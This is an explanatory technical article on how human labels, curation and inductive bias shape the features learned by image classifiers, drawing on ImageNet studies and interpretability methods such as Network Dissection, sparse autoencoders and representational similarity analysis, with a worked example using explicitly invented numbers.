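# How human annotation of training data shapes the features supervised neural networks learn

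## Labels, features and the claim to be tested

Supervised learning trains a computer system on examples that come with the right answer. People supply many of those answers by naming the animal in a photograph, outlining a tumour on a scan, or picking the better of two chatbot replies. Annotation is any such information that people add to training examples. Neural networks that learn from annotated data develop internal detectors, some of which respond to things people have words for, such as wheels, snow or the heads of dogs. A natural explanation is that the annotation produced these detectors. Most of the evidence on this comes from networks that classify photographs, and much of it from a single dataset, ImageNet.

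### How a network learns from labels

A label is the target that a network has to predict for one example. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, a philosophical paper on what AI suggests about human learning, illustrates the set-up with a pile of images, each marked "cat" or "non-cat". The network is a function f with a very large number of adjustable weights, written θ. Given an image x, it computes a probability for each category. A loss function then measures how far that output lies from the label y. For classifiers the usual loss on one image is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training lowers the average over all n examples:

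L(θ) = (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

A program trains the network by gradient descent. It calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this many times.

The labels enter this formula only at the output. Between input and output are the hidden layers, rows of simple units that each add up weighted signals from the layer before. The loss doesn't specify what those units should compute, and training changes them only to improve the final prediction. A network trained on the label "dog" may therefore develop a snout detector, but it could also get "dog" right in other ways. The philosopher Freiesleben (2023) explains this in terms of probability in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. The best possible predictor depends only on P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input. Networks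 often have more weights than training examples, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and the labels alone don't determine which one training produces.

The targets also do not have to come from people. As Rothschild points out, a language model learns by predicting a word from the text around it, and the text itself supplies the answer. Training on targets computed from the data, without human labels, is called self-supervised learning. Networks trained this way can be compared with networks trained on human labels.

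### What counts as a feature

A hidden layer's representation of an input is a list of activity levels, one per unit. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a direction in the space of these activities, that is, a weighted sum of units. If h(x) is the list of activities for image x and v is a list of weights, the strength of the feature on x is v · h(x). A single unit is the special case where v has only one nonzero entry.

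They mainly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. In its early layers they found families of units that respond to curves at different orientations, and in later layers a unit that responds to dogs' heads from any angle. They also found a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no evident connection. Another family of units fires where fine detail lies on one side and smooth blur on the other. These units seem to help locate the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. The team had not expected them, though they are easy to spot once explained.

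Human-recognisable features are features that people who have been shown examples can find in new inputs or describe consistently. They include features that nobody had named before and features that people may never use in their own vision. Human alignment, by contrast, is agreement between the similarities a network represents and those that people report.

A network can also contain a feature that doesn't affect its output. Freiesleben says a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when instances of the concept appear and if removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the prediction. The second condition concerns reliance, which is how much removing or altering a feature changes the output. Much of the disagreement about what networks "use" comes from evidence that shows only that the first condition is met.

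### The making of ImageNet

For *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took their categories from WordNet, an English database that groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets from general to specific. They entered each category's synonyms into several image search engines, sometimes adding the parent category ("whippet dog"), and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate images per category on average, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

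Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, cleaned the set of candidate images. Each worker saw the definition of one category and a group of candidates, and marked the images that contained an object in that category. Several workers voted on each image, and the number of votes needed varied with the category: two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that an image showed a "cat", but only 83% that it showed a "Burmese cat". An image that passed received the category as its label, which did not record how the vote had split. A soft label would have kept that information by giving, for instance, the share of annotators who chose each category.

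Most researchers use "ImageNet" to mean a subset made for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose its 1,000 categories. They first drew categories at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they dropped categories that were hard to locate in a picture, such as "New Zealand beach", and in 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. The final list includes 120 dog breeds, and the training set has 1,281,167 images with one label each.

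The workers had limited say over the labels. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, stress that the search query fixed each image's label before any worker saw it. Workers could only accept or reject that label, without knowing what the other categories were. When Tsipras and colleagues had 10,000 of the images annotated again, 2,156 contained objects from more than one category, and in 650 of these most annotators chose a different main object from the one in the ImageNet label. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-examined all 50,000 images in the validation set, which researchers use to test networks. They judge that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect, a third of the images deserve several labels, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

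These figures seem inconsistent with the 99.7% precision that Deng and colleagues measured. Part of the gap probably comes from the question asked. People asked whether a picture shows a given breed of terrier will often say yes to a similar breed, and the mistake appears only when someone compares the alternatives. Volkov and colleagues also rewrote some class definitions as they went, so the two numbers do not measure quite the same thing.

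People thus chose ImageNet's categories and voted on which photographs to include. The second kind of choice is called curation, which means the human decisions about which examples enter a dataset, labelled or not. Anyone who trains a network on ImageNet uses the results of both choices together.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim to be tested is that human labels make networks use the features humans use. The weak form is that human labels lead a network to learn a larger share of human-recognisable features than it would have learned from the same images without the labels.

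According to Freiesleben, much of the machine-learning community believes something close to the strong form. The reasoning is that networks now perform tasks that only people could perform before, and people rely on concepts to perform them, so the networks must have acquired the same concepts. This inference holds only if there is one way to do the task. To show that there are several, Freiesleben describes four kinds of features that an imagined network might use to distinguish sweaters from shoes.

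| Kind of feature | Example | Predicts the class beyond this dataset? | Do people use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | the shape of the object | yes | yes |
| Likely cue that people use | pleats, shoelaces | usually | yes |
| Likely cue that people do not use | a texture typical of sweaters | usually | no |
| Spurious | colours, fabrics or backgrounds peculiar to the dataset | no | no |

Each of these lowers the loss, and the label "sweater" does not favour those at the top of the table over those at the bottom. Freiesleben concludes that networks learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that most useful concepts are non-human. If that is right, the strong form of the claim is false as a general statement.

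The classification also shows that a feature can be recognisable and still be the wrong one. Freiesleben cites a network that separated huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. Anyone can recognise snow, but here it is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being what the label means. Annotation can also create shortcuts. Tsipras and colleagues describe one involving two ImageNet categories, "military uniform" and "pickelhaube", the spiked Prussian helmet. When a picture labelled "pickelhaube" shows both, annotators tend to call the uniform the main object, yet networks still predict "pickelhaube". The likely reason is that uniforms are common in the pictures found under "pickelhaube", while the helmet is rare in those found under "military uniform". Both labels and the notion of a uniform come from people, but no person would infer "pickelhaube" from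 a uniform in this way.

The strong form can also be read as saying that a network acquires a human concept only if somebody labels it. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, reported evidence against this reading when they found that networks trained only to name scenes develop detectors for objects. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined the units of a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its labels included "airfield" and "runway" but not "airplane". For each unit, they compared the image regions where it was most active with the regions that a separate program had marked as showing some object, part, material or colour. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object. One unit, tested on ImageNet pictures, distinguished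 airplanes from other things with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

Freiesleben is less impressed by the details of an earlier version of this method. A unit counts as a match when the two regions overlap by as little as 4% of their combined area, and the airplane unit reaches only 9%. This objection counts more against the idea that one unit stores one concept than against the idea that the network relies on such units. When Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 units most important for "ski resort", the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy over all scenes hardly changed. The four most important of those units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

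None of this bears on the weak form of the claim, which is about a difference between two networks. Finding recognisable features in one labelled network, however many, cannot establish that difference.

### Three rival explanations

Bau and colleagues recognised this difficulty and suggested two possible explanations. A taxonomy of hundreds of scenes might already encode the distinctions needed to learn about objects, or a network might learn about objects from the pictures alone. The second explanation is **data structure**. Objects such as trees and ovens recur with their parts together, so any system that has to predict or reproduce photographs will gain from keeping track of them. To test this explanation, Bau and colleagues examined a generator, a network trained without annotations to produce images that resemble a given collection, in this case of kitchens. One of its middle layers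 held 19 units matched to whole objects and 41 matched to parts of objects. This is good evidence that recognisable features can form without labels, but we can learn little from it about whether labels add any, because the generator and the classifier differed in architecture, task and training images.

People also choose which images go into a dataset, which is called **curation**. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) asked what ImageNet would look like if nobody had inspected the images. They searched LAION, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, for captions that matched ImageNet's categories, and obtained 822,000 images in 915 categories. Networks trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the new set. CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, did about equally well on both sets, so the new images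 do not seem to be inherently harder. They are more varied, since images in almost two-thirds of the categories resembled one another significantly less than in ImageNet.

Shirali and Hardt attribute the difference to the information available for each selection. A caption carries little information about its picture, so choosing by caption keeps most of the natural variety. A worker who looks at the whole picture can accept or reject it for anything in it, including how typical it looks. Consistent with this, Shirali and Hardt found that in a later remake of ImageNet, the images that fewer workers had accepted were closer to the caption-based set. Human ideas of what a thing looks like can therefore enter a dataset through the choice of pictures, and deleting the labels afterwards would not remove those ideas.

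**Inductive bias** is the tendency of an architecture and training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In the convolutional networks common in vision, each unit receives signals only from a small neighbourhood, which makes local patterns such as edges, curves and textures easy to learn. Olah and colleagues report curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. Either the networks' design or the curves in the photographs could explain this, and most probably both do. All three explanations can hold at once, and the labels can also contribute. An experiment can at best estimate how much each contributes to a given feature.

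### What hangs on the answer

The question bears on a hypothesis from AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes that many different kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. The paper divides the hypothesis into three claims: most physical systems allow such short summaries of whatever about them matters at a distance (abstractability), these summaries are the concepts people use every day (human-compatibility), and a wide variety of learners come to use them (convergence). People care about trees, cars and other people rather than particles, so it becomes much easier to specify what they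 want from machines if the machines form the same concepts.

How strongly a recognisable feature in an image classifier supports convergence depends on how likely the feature would be if the hypothesis were false. The dog-head detector in InceptionV1 is weak evidence. The network's 1,000 labels include 120 dog breeds, so such a detector would be useful for classifying the images whether or not learners in general converge on the concept "dog". The airplane unit in the scene classifier is stronger evidence because no label named airplanes, though "airfield" and "runway" come close. Stronger still are the tree units that Bau and colleagues found in a generator trained without annotations on pictures of churches. Switching off 20 of these units removed more than half of the tree area from the generated scenes. Even there, people had taken the photographs and decided which ones to collect.

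## How to isolate the effect of labels in an experiment

To find out what labels contribute, a researcher needs two networks that differ only in their labels. Let T(X, ℓ, s) be the network that results from training on the images X with the labelling ℓ. The seed s is a number that fixes the random choices in training, mainly the initial weights and the order of the images. The architecture and training recipe stay the same throughout. Let M be a measurement on the finished network, such as the share of its features that people recognise. The effect of labelling ℓ₁ relative to labelling ℓ₀ is then

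effect = average over s of [M(T(X, ℓ₁, s)) − M(T(X, ℓ₀, s))]

This counterfactual definition compares a network with the one the same images would have produced under other labels. The size of "the effect of human labels" is therefore undefined until the researcher specifies which labels would replace them. The researcher can then observe both outcomes by training twice from identical initial weights, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it.

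Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, came close to this design with artificial images. They generated 100,000 images combining ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, then trained networks to classify images from this set by shape, texture or colour, using the same initial weights for each task. The three properties were uncorrelated in the training images, so a network could not use colour to guess shape. Such properties are rarely uncorrelated in photographs. Bananas, for example, are both curved and yellow, so a network could learn the label "banana" from either property.

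### What each comparison isolates

The alternatives to human categories differ in what they take away.

| Labelling | Source of the labels | What a comparison with human categories isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Human categories | People name or confirm what an image shows | (reference) |
| Human categories, merged or split arbitrarily | A program joins "tabby cat" with "fire engine", or divides "dog" in two by coin toss | Whether the grouping has to make sense to people, and what the number of classes does by itself |
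| Machine-derived categories | A program groups images that have similar representations in another network | Whether people's groupings add anything to regularities in the images |
| Random labels | A program draws a class for each image by lot | How much depends on there being any connection between image and label |
| Measured outcome | An instrument or a later event, such as the result of a blood test | Whether the target has to be a human judgement |
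| None | The network trains on targets computed from the images, or does not train at all | What human labels add to learning from images alone, or to the bare architecture |

For a network that starts from random weights, the class names don't matter, only which examples are grouped together. Renaming the classes is a useful control when the network has already learned the old names. *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (2022) describes such a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One condition shifted every class name by a fixed number of places, so the network had to relearn the names but could keep the groups. The early layers hardly changed. Random labels on the same images changed the representations more, and the more random the labels, the larger the change.

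However, *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments in which networks trained first on random labels then learned the real labels faster than networks starting from scratch. The networks trained on random labels must have learned something useful from the images, so subtracting their score also removes that contribution.

Machine-derived categories are independent of human labels only if the network that produced them was trained without such labels. Clusters from a network trained on ImageNet's labels may reproduce much of ImageNet's taxonomy. Training without labels (the row "none") requires a different loss function, so a comparison with it changes the training task as well as the labels.

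### Differences that can pass for a label effect

Published comparisons seldom change the labels alone. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues counted the units that match a human concept in a range of networks. They found more after training on Places, a collection of scene photographs, than after training on ImageNet. But Places has different pictures, more of them, and 205 or 365 categories rather than ImageNet's 1,000. Any of these differences could explain the result. Bau, Zhou and colleagues suggest that object detectors help a network recognise a scene because a scene contains several objects.

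The number of classes also affects how much information each label can carry. A label from K equally common classes carries log₂ K bits, which is 1 bit for two classes, 3.3 for ten and about 10 for a thousand. A study that compares 1,000 human categories with ten machine-made clusters therefore gives the first network about three times as much label information per image as the second. Soft labels and captions can carry even more. Extra classes do not always add useful information. Splitting every class in two by coin toss adds one bit to each label, but that bit is unrelated to the image.

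An experiment can also change the format of the target while keeping the classes the same. *Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification* (2021) trained networks to produce an encoding of the spoken class name, or a shuffled version of that encoding, instead of an ordinary category. Both gave about the same accuracy as ordinary labels. The shuffled version is a good control because it has as many numbers per label as the speech encoding but lacks its structure. If the two networks learned different features, the structure of speech would be the likely cause.

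Weights from an earlier training run are shaped by the data and labels used in that run, so a network that starts from them can reflect human categories even if the experiment supplies none. Differences in task accuracy are harder to deal with. A network that failed to learn its task may have few recognisable features for that reason alone, so there is a case for comparing networks of equal accuracy. But good labels may produce such features partly by improving accuracy, and then matching the networks removes part of the effect. Matching is impossible with random labels, because they can't be predicted for new images. It makes sense to report results both at equal accuracy and after equal training.

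Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that two networks learned the same features, because a task can have several solutions. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) describes a hypothetical network that separates pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. The paper proposes generating images that two networks classify differently, then asking people what they see. People's answers can't match both networks, so each image is evidence against at least one of them.

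### Human choices that remain without labels

Human choices can still influence a network after the labels are removed, through curation, as the comparison of ImageNet with LAION suggested, and through data augmentation, the random alteration of training images. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that human supervision can remain even without labels. A photographer centres the object in the frame, and the makers of a dataset keep the picture because it suits their purpose. A network that learns from this picture without a label still benefits from both decisions. Collecting images from the web does not avoid the problem. When Lao searched for "tiger", the top results mostly showed standard poses in centred compositions, and many of the results for "cup" had the handle on the right.

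Training methods add their own assumptions. Contrastive learning, a common form of self-supervised learning, trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of one image and different representations to different images. This works well if each image has one main object that remains recognisable after cropping and recolouring, but two crops of a street scene may show different things. The people who choose the alterations also judge what doesn't matter in an image. Lao points out that mirroring an image is harmless for most objects but can reverse the meaning of a road sign.

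Lao's most direct evidence comes from DINO, a family of self-supervised vision networks. Their accuracy on ImageNet rose with more training data as long as the pictures centred on objects, but dropped when the added pictures were more generic. This shows that the method depends on curation. But most ImageNet pictures also centre on objects, so part of the drop may have occurred only because the generic pictures were less like the test pictures.

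Lao also counted papers at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The share with "unsupervised" in the title fell from nearly 4% in 2021 to about 1% in 2025. Among the 287 such papers from 2020 to 2025, a growing share relied on networks that others had already trained, often DINO or CLIP. These counts describe researchers' habits and don't measure what the networks learn. But CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so an "unsupervised" method that starts from CLIP does not belong in the last row of the table above.

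One objection is that every learning method needs assumptions, so on this view no method would count as unsupervised. Lao accepts the premise and replies that researchers should therefore state their assumptions, including how they selected the images, which alterations they applied and what any earlier training used. Lao also grants that some assumptions, such as that a dog moves separately from the lawn behind it, come from geometry or motion and are not specifically human.

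Under the counterfactual definition, curation alone cannot produce a difference between two networks trained on the same images, because the curation is the same for both. It can still raise both networks' scores, and the size of the label effect may vary between image sets.

### Present in a layer, or used for the output

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the activity of a network's layer while the network stays fixed. A linear probe computes the probability of each possible value of a property as softmax(W h(x) + b), where h(x) is the layer's activity for image x, W and b are the probe's own weights, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. If the probe can distinguish red images from blue ones, the layer contains information about colour in an easily extracted form.

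Information that a probe finds in a trained network may have been there before training. Hermann and Lampinen applied probes to an untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and decoded colour perfectly from its last convolutional layer. They also decoded shape and texture well above chance. After training, the labelled property was generally easier to decode, while the other two were harder to decode but still above chance. A probe's success on a network trained with labels is therefore hard to interpret without the untrained network's score for comparison.

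A feature can also account for more of the variation in a network's activity without the network relying on it more. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two properties of a list of 32 binary numbers. The easy property was the value of one number, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks computed both correctly on new lists, through separate outputs, so both properties had the same role in the behaviour. Yet the easy one accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Plotted along its two directions of greatest variation, the layer's activity formed two clusters that depended only on the easy property. The gap narrowed but did not close when the networks were trained on the hard property first.

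To measure how much a network relies on a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and observe how the output changes, as in the earlier experiment that switched off the units for snow and mountains in a scene classifier. A researcher can also change the image, as in the cue-conflict test, which combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. However, setting a unit inside the network to zero can produce a state that no photograph would cause, and the output may then change because of this abnormal state rather than the missing feature.

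### Network Dissection and its vocabulary

Whether people would recognise a feature is a separate question. Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, answers it with a fixed list of concepts. They assembled a dataset in which people had marked the regions of images that show 584 kinds of object, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials and other concepts, while a program marked 11 colours. For each unit k, their program finds a threshold that the activity exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations. The locations above the threshold form a mask M_k(x) on each image x. If L_c(x) is the region marked with concept c, the match between unit and concept is

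IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

with sums over the images. A unit counts as a detector for its best concept if the score exceeds 0.04, the low threshold that Freiesleben criticises. Bau and colleagues reply in effect that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of the networks stable.

The fixed list makes networks comparable, but it could bias a test of labels. A unit that responds to something recognisable but missing from the list gets a low score. This would probably happen to the units Olah and colleagues found that respond to boundaries between sharp detail and blur. Since the list is rich in objects and scenes, it may also favour networks trained on object and scene labels. The automatic descriptions are also less reliable in early layers. Raters accepted 71% of them for the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet but only 37% for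 the first.

Another complication is that the method examines units one at a time. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer, replacing each unit with a weighted mixture of all of them. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation lost no information, since the next layer could undo it and produce the same outputs. A change in training could therefore lower the count by spreading the same features over more units. Batch normalisation, which rescales activity during training, lowered the count considerably, and Bau and colleagues suspect that this spreading is the reason. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, likewise reports wide variation between architectures and training sets.

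### Forced-choice tests with people

A test with human participants doesn't require a list of concepts. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people up to nine images that strongly activate a unit and up to nine that activate it least. Participants then chose which of two new images also strongly activates the unit. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when the examples were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts did no better than lay people.

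In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the test to 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Scores with photographs were around 80% for every network. Two of the networks were trained on captioned images, but their data also differed from ImageNet in amount and curation, so comparing them with the ImageNet networks cannot isolate the effect of captions.

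These scores cover only a unit's most extreme responses. When Zimmermann and colleagues drew the new images from around the 99th percentile of activity rather than the very top, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. A participant who has learned what activates a unit most strongly may still be unable to predict its response to most images.

Participants can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) describes a unit that responds to fish scales. The images that activate it most show fish and those that activate it least show, say, dogs, so people can pass the test by sorting fish from dogs without noticing the scales. This is a serious flaw when comparing labellings, because training on human categories probably produces more units that respond to a single category,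 and these would raise the score even if the patterns behind them were no easier to see. Colin and colleagues tried to fix this by choosing weakly activating images from the same or related categories, but after inspecting the trials, they judged that this had only partly worked. A 2026 study that asks people to point to features and name them includes a control experiment on forced-choice tests.

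With this control in place, they compared single units with directions that combine several units. In ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, people were right on 76.2% of trials for units and 85.1% for directions. In the older VGG16, the figures were 77.1% and 81.5%. The two networks therefore score about the same on units, but ResNet50 scores significantly higher on directions. Testing single units may partly explain the finding of almost no difference between nine networks.

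### Sparse autoencoders

To find such directions Colin and colleagues factorised the activity of a layer into non-negative parts. Sparse autoencoders serve the same purpose and have become a common tool. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses the activity h as a longer list z in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from it:

z = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)
ĥ = W_d z + b_d
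loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises large entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of z corresponds to a direction in the original activity, and often to a pattern that people can recognise. The training uses no concept labels, so the entries are not limited to concepts chosen in advance. People still have to look at the images that activate each entry most strongly and decide what it means.

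Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, also use the method to test reliance. They compute z and the reconstruction ĥ, and record the error h − ĥ. They then change one entry of z, rebuild the activity, add the error back and compare the network's outputs before and after the change. Adding the error back ensures that imperfect reconstruction does not cause the difference. For instance, suppressing an entry for a bird's markings changed the predicted species in the expected way.

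Stevens and colleagues also compared CLIP with DINOv2, which learned from images alone. In CLIP they found an entry that responds to Brazilian landmarks, the flag and a well-known pavement pattern, and another that responds to crashes in both photographs and cartoons. The closest entries in DINOv2 did not respond reliably to these concepts. They credit the difference to learning from language. This is plausible, because CLIP's training captions name countries, but the two networks also differ in their training images and methods. The evidence is a few examples that the team inspected by hand.

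Reassuringly, autoencoder results depend mostly on the network under study. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 sparse autoencoders on five vision networks, using the same ImageNet pictures. The choice of network explained over 60% of the variance on five of their seven measures, and over 90% on three. But autoencoders that were good by one measure were not always good by another. Those with lower reconstruction error did not reliably preserve more of what a later task needs, so a study of labels should choose its measure in advance.

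### The limits of feature visualisation

The synthetic images in the forced-choice tests come from feature visualisation, in which a program starts with noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a unit's activity. Much of what people believe about how vision networks work internally is based on such images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that they can be completely misleading. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images and routes them differently. The visualisations could then show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

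Ordinary networks are unlikely to contain such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified one. If a visualisation of the class "cat" explains how the network handles cats, it should activate the network much as cat photographs do. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the activity it produced was only about as similar to that of cat photographs as the activity produced by photographs of unrelated classes. They also proved that knowing which inputs give a function its highest and lowest values reveals almost nothing about its values in between, unless one already knows a great deal about the function. They recommend using visualisation to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. A researcher who compared two labellings by the appearance of such pictures could be misled in the same ways.

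### Comparing whole representations

Human alignment, the agreement between a network's similarities and people's, calls for a method that looks at all the units together. Representational similarity analysis is the usual choice. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed it for neuroscience, where researchers had no way to pair the units of a model with the cells of a brain. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, set out the procedure. The researcher shows a system n images and computes a dissimilarity for every pair:

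d_ij = 1 − r(h(x_i), h(x_j))

Here r is the Pearson correlation across units. It is near 1 when two images produce nearly the same pattern of activity, which makes the dissimilarity near 0. A set of n images gives n(n − 1)/2 dissimilarities, one for each pair. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* uses 96 images, which gives 4,560 pairs. Researchers can then compare one system's values with another's, or with people's judgements of how different the same images are. Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation for this comparison because it depends only on how similarly the two systems order the pairs.

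If dissimilarity were measured by Euclidean distance instead of correlation, the rotation that removed 80% of the detectors would leave every dissimilarity unchanged. A labelling could therefore change the number of recognisable units without affecting alignment.

The method is also sensitive to how strongly a layer represents each feature. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained to report both an easy and a hard property had nearly the same similarity structure as networks trained to report only the easy one. Someone who saw only the similarity score would conclude that the networks made little use of the hard property. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) reports that, in simulations, stronger correlations among irrelevant features made the analysis markedly worse at picking the correct model. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically that, for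 linear networks, the analysis tracks what networks compute only when additional constraints force a unique similarity structure. A difference in alignment between two labellings is therefore a reason to test, by intervention, whether the networks differ in the features they rely on.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a team has two equally large sets of photographs covering the same categories. People inspected every picture in one set, and a program chose the pictures in the other by caption. The team labels each set in three ways: with human categories, with machine-derived categories that match the human ones in number and size, and with random labels. It trains five networks with different seeds for each of the six combinations, 30 in all, and asks people to identify a sample of features from each network. The table gives the average percentage of these features that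 people recognise. All the numbers are invented.

| | Human categories | Machine-derived categories | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected images | 62 | 56 | 40 |
| Images chosen by caption | 52 | 50 | 38 |

Using human rather than machine-derived categories adds 6 points (62 − 56) on the inspected images and 2 points (52 − 50) on the others, an average of 4. Human categories beat random labels by 22 and 14 points, an average of 18, but machine-derived categories also beat random labels, by an average of 14. A team that used only the random baseline might have credited human judgement with the full 18-point gain, most of which required no human labels.

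The curation effect is the difference between the rows. It is 10 points with human categories, 6 with machine-derived ones and 2 with random labels, for an average of 6. The interaction measures whether the label effect depends on the images. For human and machine-derived categories, it is (62 − 56) − (52 − 50) = 4 points. Taken at face value, this means human labels improve a network's performance more when people have also inspected the images.

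Now suppose that networks in the same cell of the table differ only in their seeds, and that their scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. Each average of five then has a standard error of 3/√5 ≈ 1.3 points. Combining the cells gives these estimates:

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label effect, human against machine-derived | 4 | 1.3 | 1.2 to 6.8 |
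| Curation effect, average over labellings | 6 | 1.1 | 3.7 to 8.3 |
| Interaction, human against machine-derived | 4 | 2.7 | −1.5 to 9.5 |

The label effect and the interaction are both 4 points, but only the label effect is clearly above zero. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is twice as large. The results are compatible with labels having the same effect on both image sets, but also with labels having a much larger effect on inspected images. With ten seeds per cell and the same averages and spread, the interval for the interaction would run from about 0.2 to 7.8, barely excluding zero.

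Recruiting more participants would make each network's score more precise, but the networks would still differ from seed to seed. Bau and colleagues trained their AlexNet three more times from new initial weights and found similar numbers of detectors, so this variation may be small for some measures, but it has to be checked for each one. Using the same five seeds for every labelling can help if networks with the same seed tend to score high or low together. The random labels should also be drawn afresh for every seed, or the result may hold only for one draw.

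## How a label changes what hidden units compute

A word attached to a photograph alters units deep inside a network through the gradient, the set of slopes that determines which way the training program adjusts each weight. Comparing labellings can show how much the labels matter, but it doesn't explain this mechanism.

### The error signal

Let h be the activity of the last hidden layer for one image, and let W be the output weights, with one row per class. The network computes a score for each class, z = Wh, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p. Write the label as a list y with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, which is known as a one-hot label. The usual loss for classifiers, also called cross-entropy, is then

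loss = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ = −z_correct + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The derivative of the first term is −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The derivative of the second term is pₖ. Together they give

∂loss/∂z = p − y

so the error at the output is simply the prediction minus the label. The chain rule then carries this error to the output weights and to the hidden layer:

∂loss/∂W = (p − y)hᵀ
∂loss/∂h = Wᵀ(p − y)

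Training moves the network's parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient. To compute the gradient, backpropagation starts with the output error p − y, the predicted probabilities minus the label, and passes it down through the layers. Each layer multiplies the error by its own weights and blocks it at units that are switched off. For each image, a hidden unit receives a single number, which measures how much the loss would change if the unit were slightly more active. The label affects this number only through p − y, and the number does not specify what the unit should detect.

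Suppose a network that classifies images as "dog", "cat" or "car" receives a photograph of a dog on grass. One hidden unit responds to floppy ears and another to grass, and both have activity 1. Each connects to the "dog" output with weight 0.5, to "cat" with 0.2 and to "car" with 0.

| Class | Score z | Probability p | p − y if the label is "dog" | p − y if the label is "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
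| dog | 1.0 | 0.52 | −0.48 | 0.52 |
| cat | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.71 |
| car | 0.0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

With the label "dog", the gradient for the ear unit is 0.5 × (−0.48) + 0.2 × 0.29 = −0.18, so training makes the unit more active on such images. With the label "cat", the gradient is +0.12, so training makes the unit less active. The grass unit has the same gradient as the ear unit under each label, so changing the label reverses the direction of learning for both units but does not strengthen the response to ears over the response to grass.

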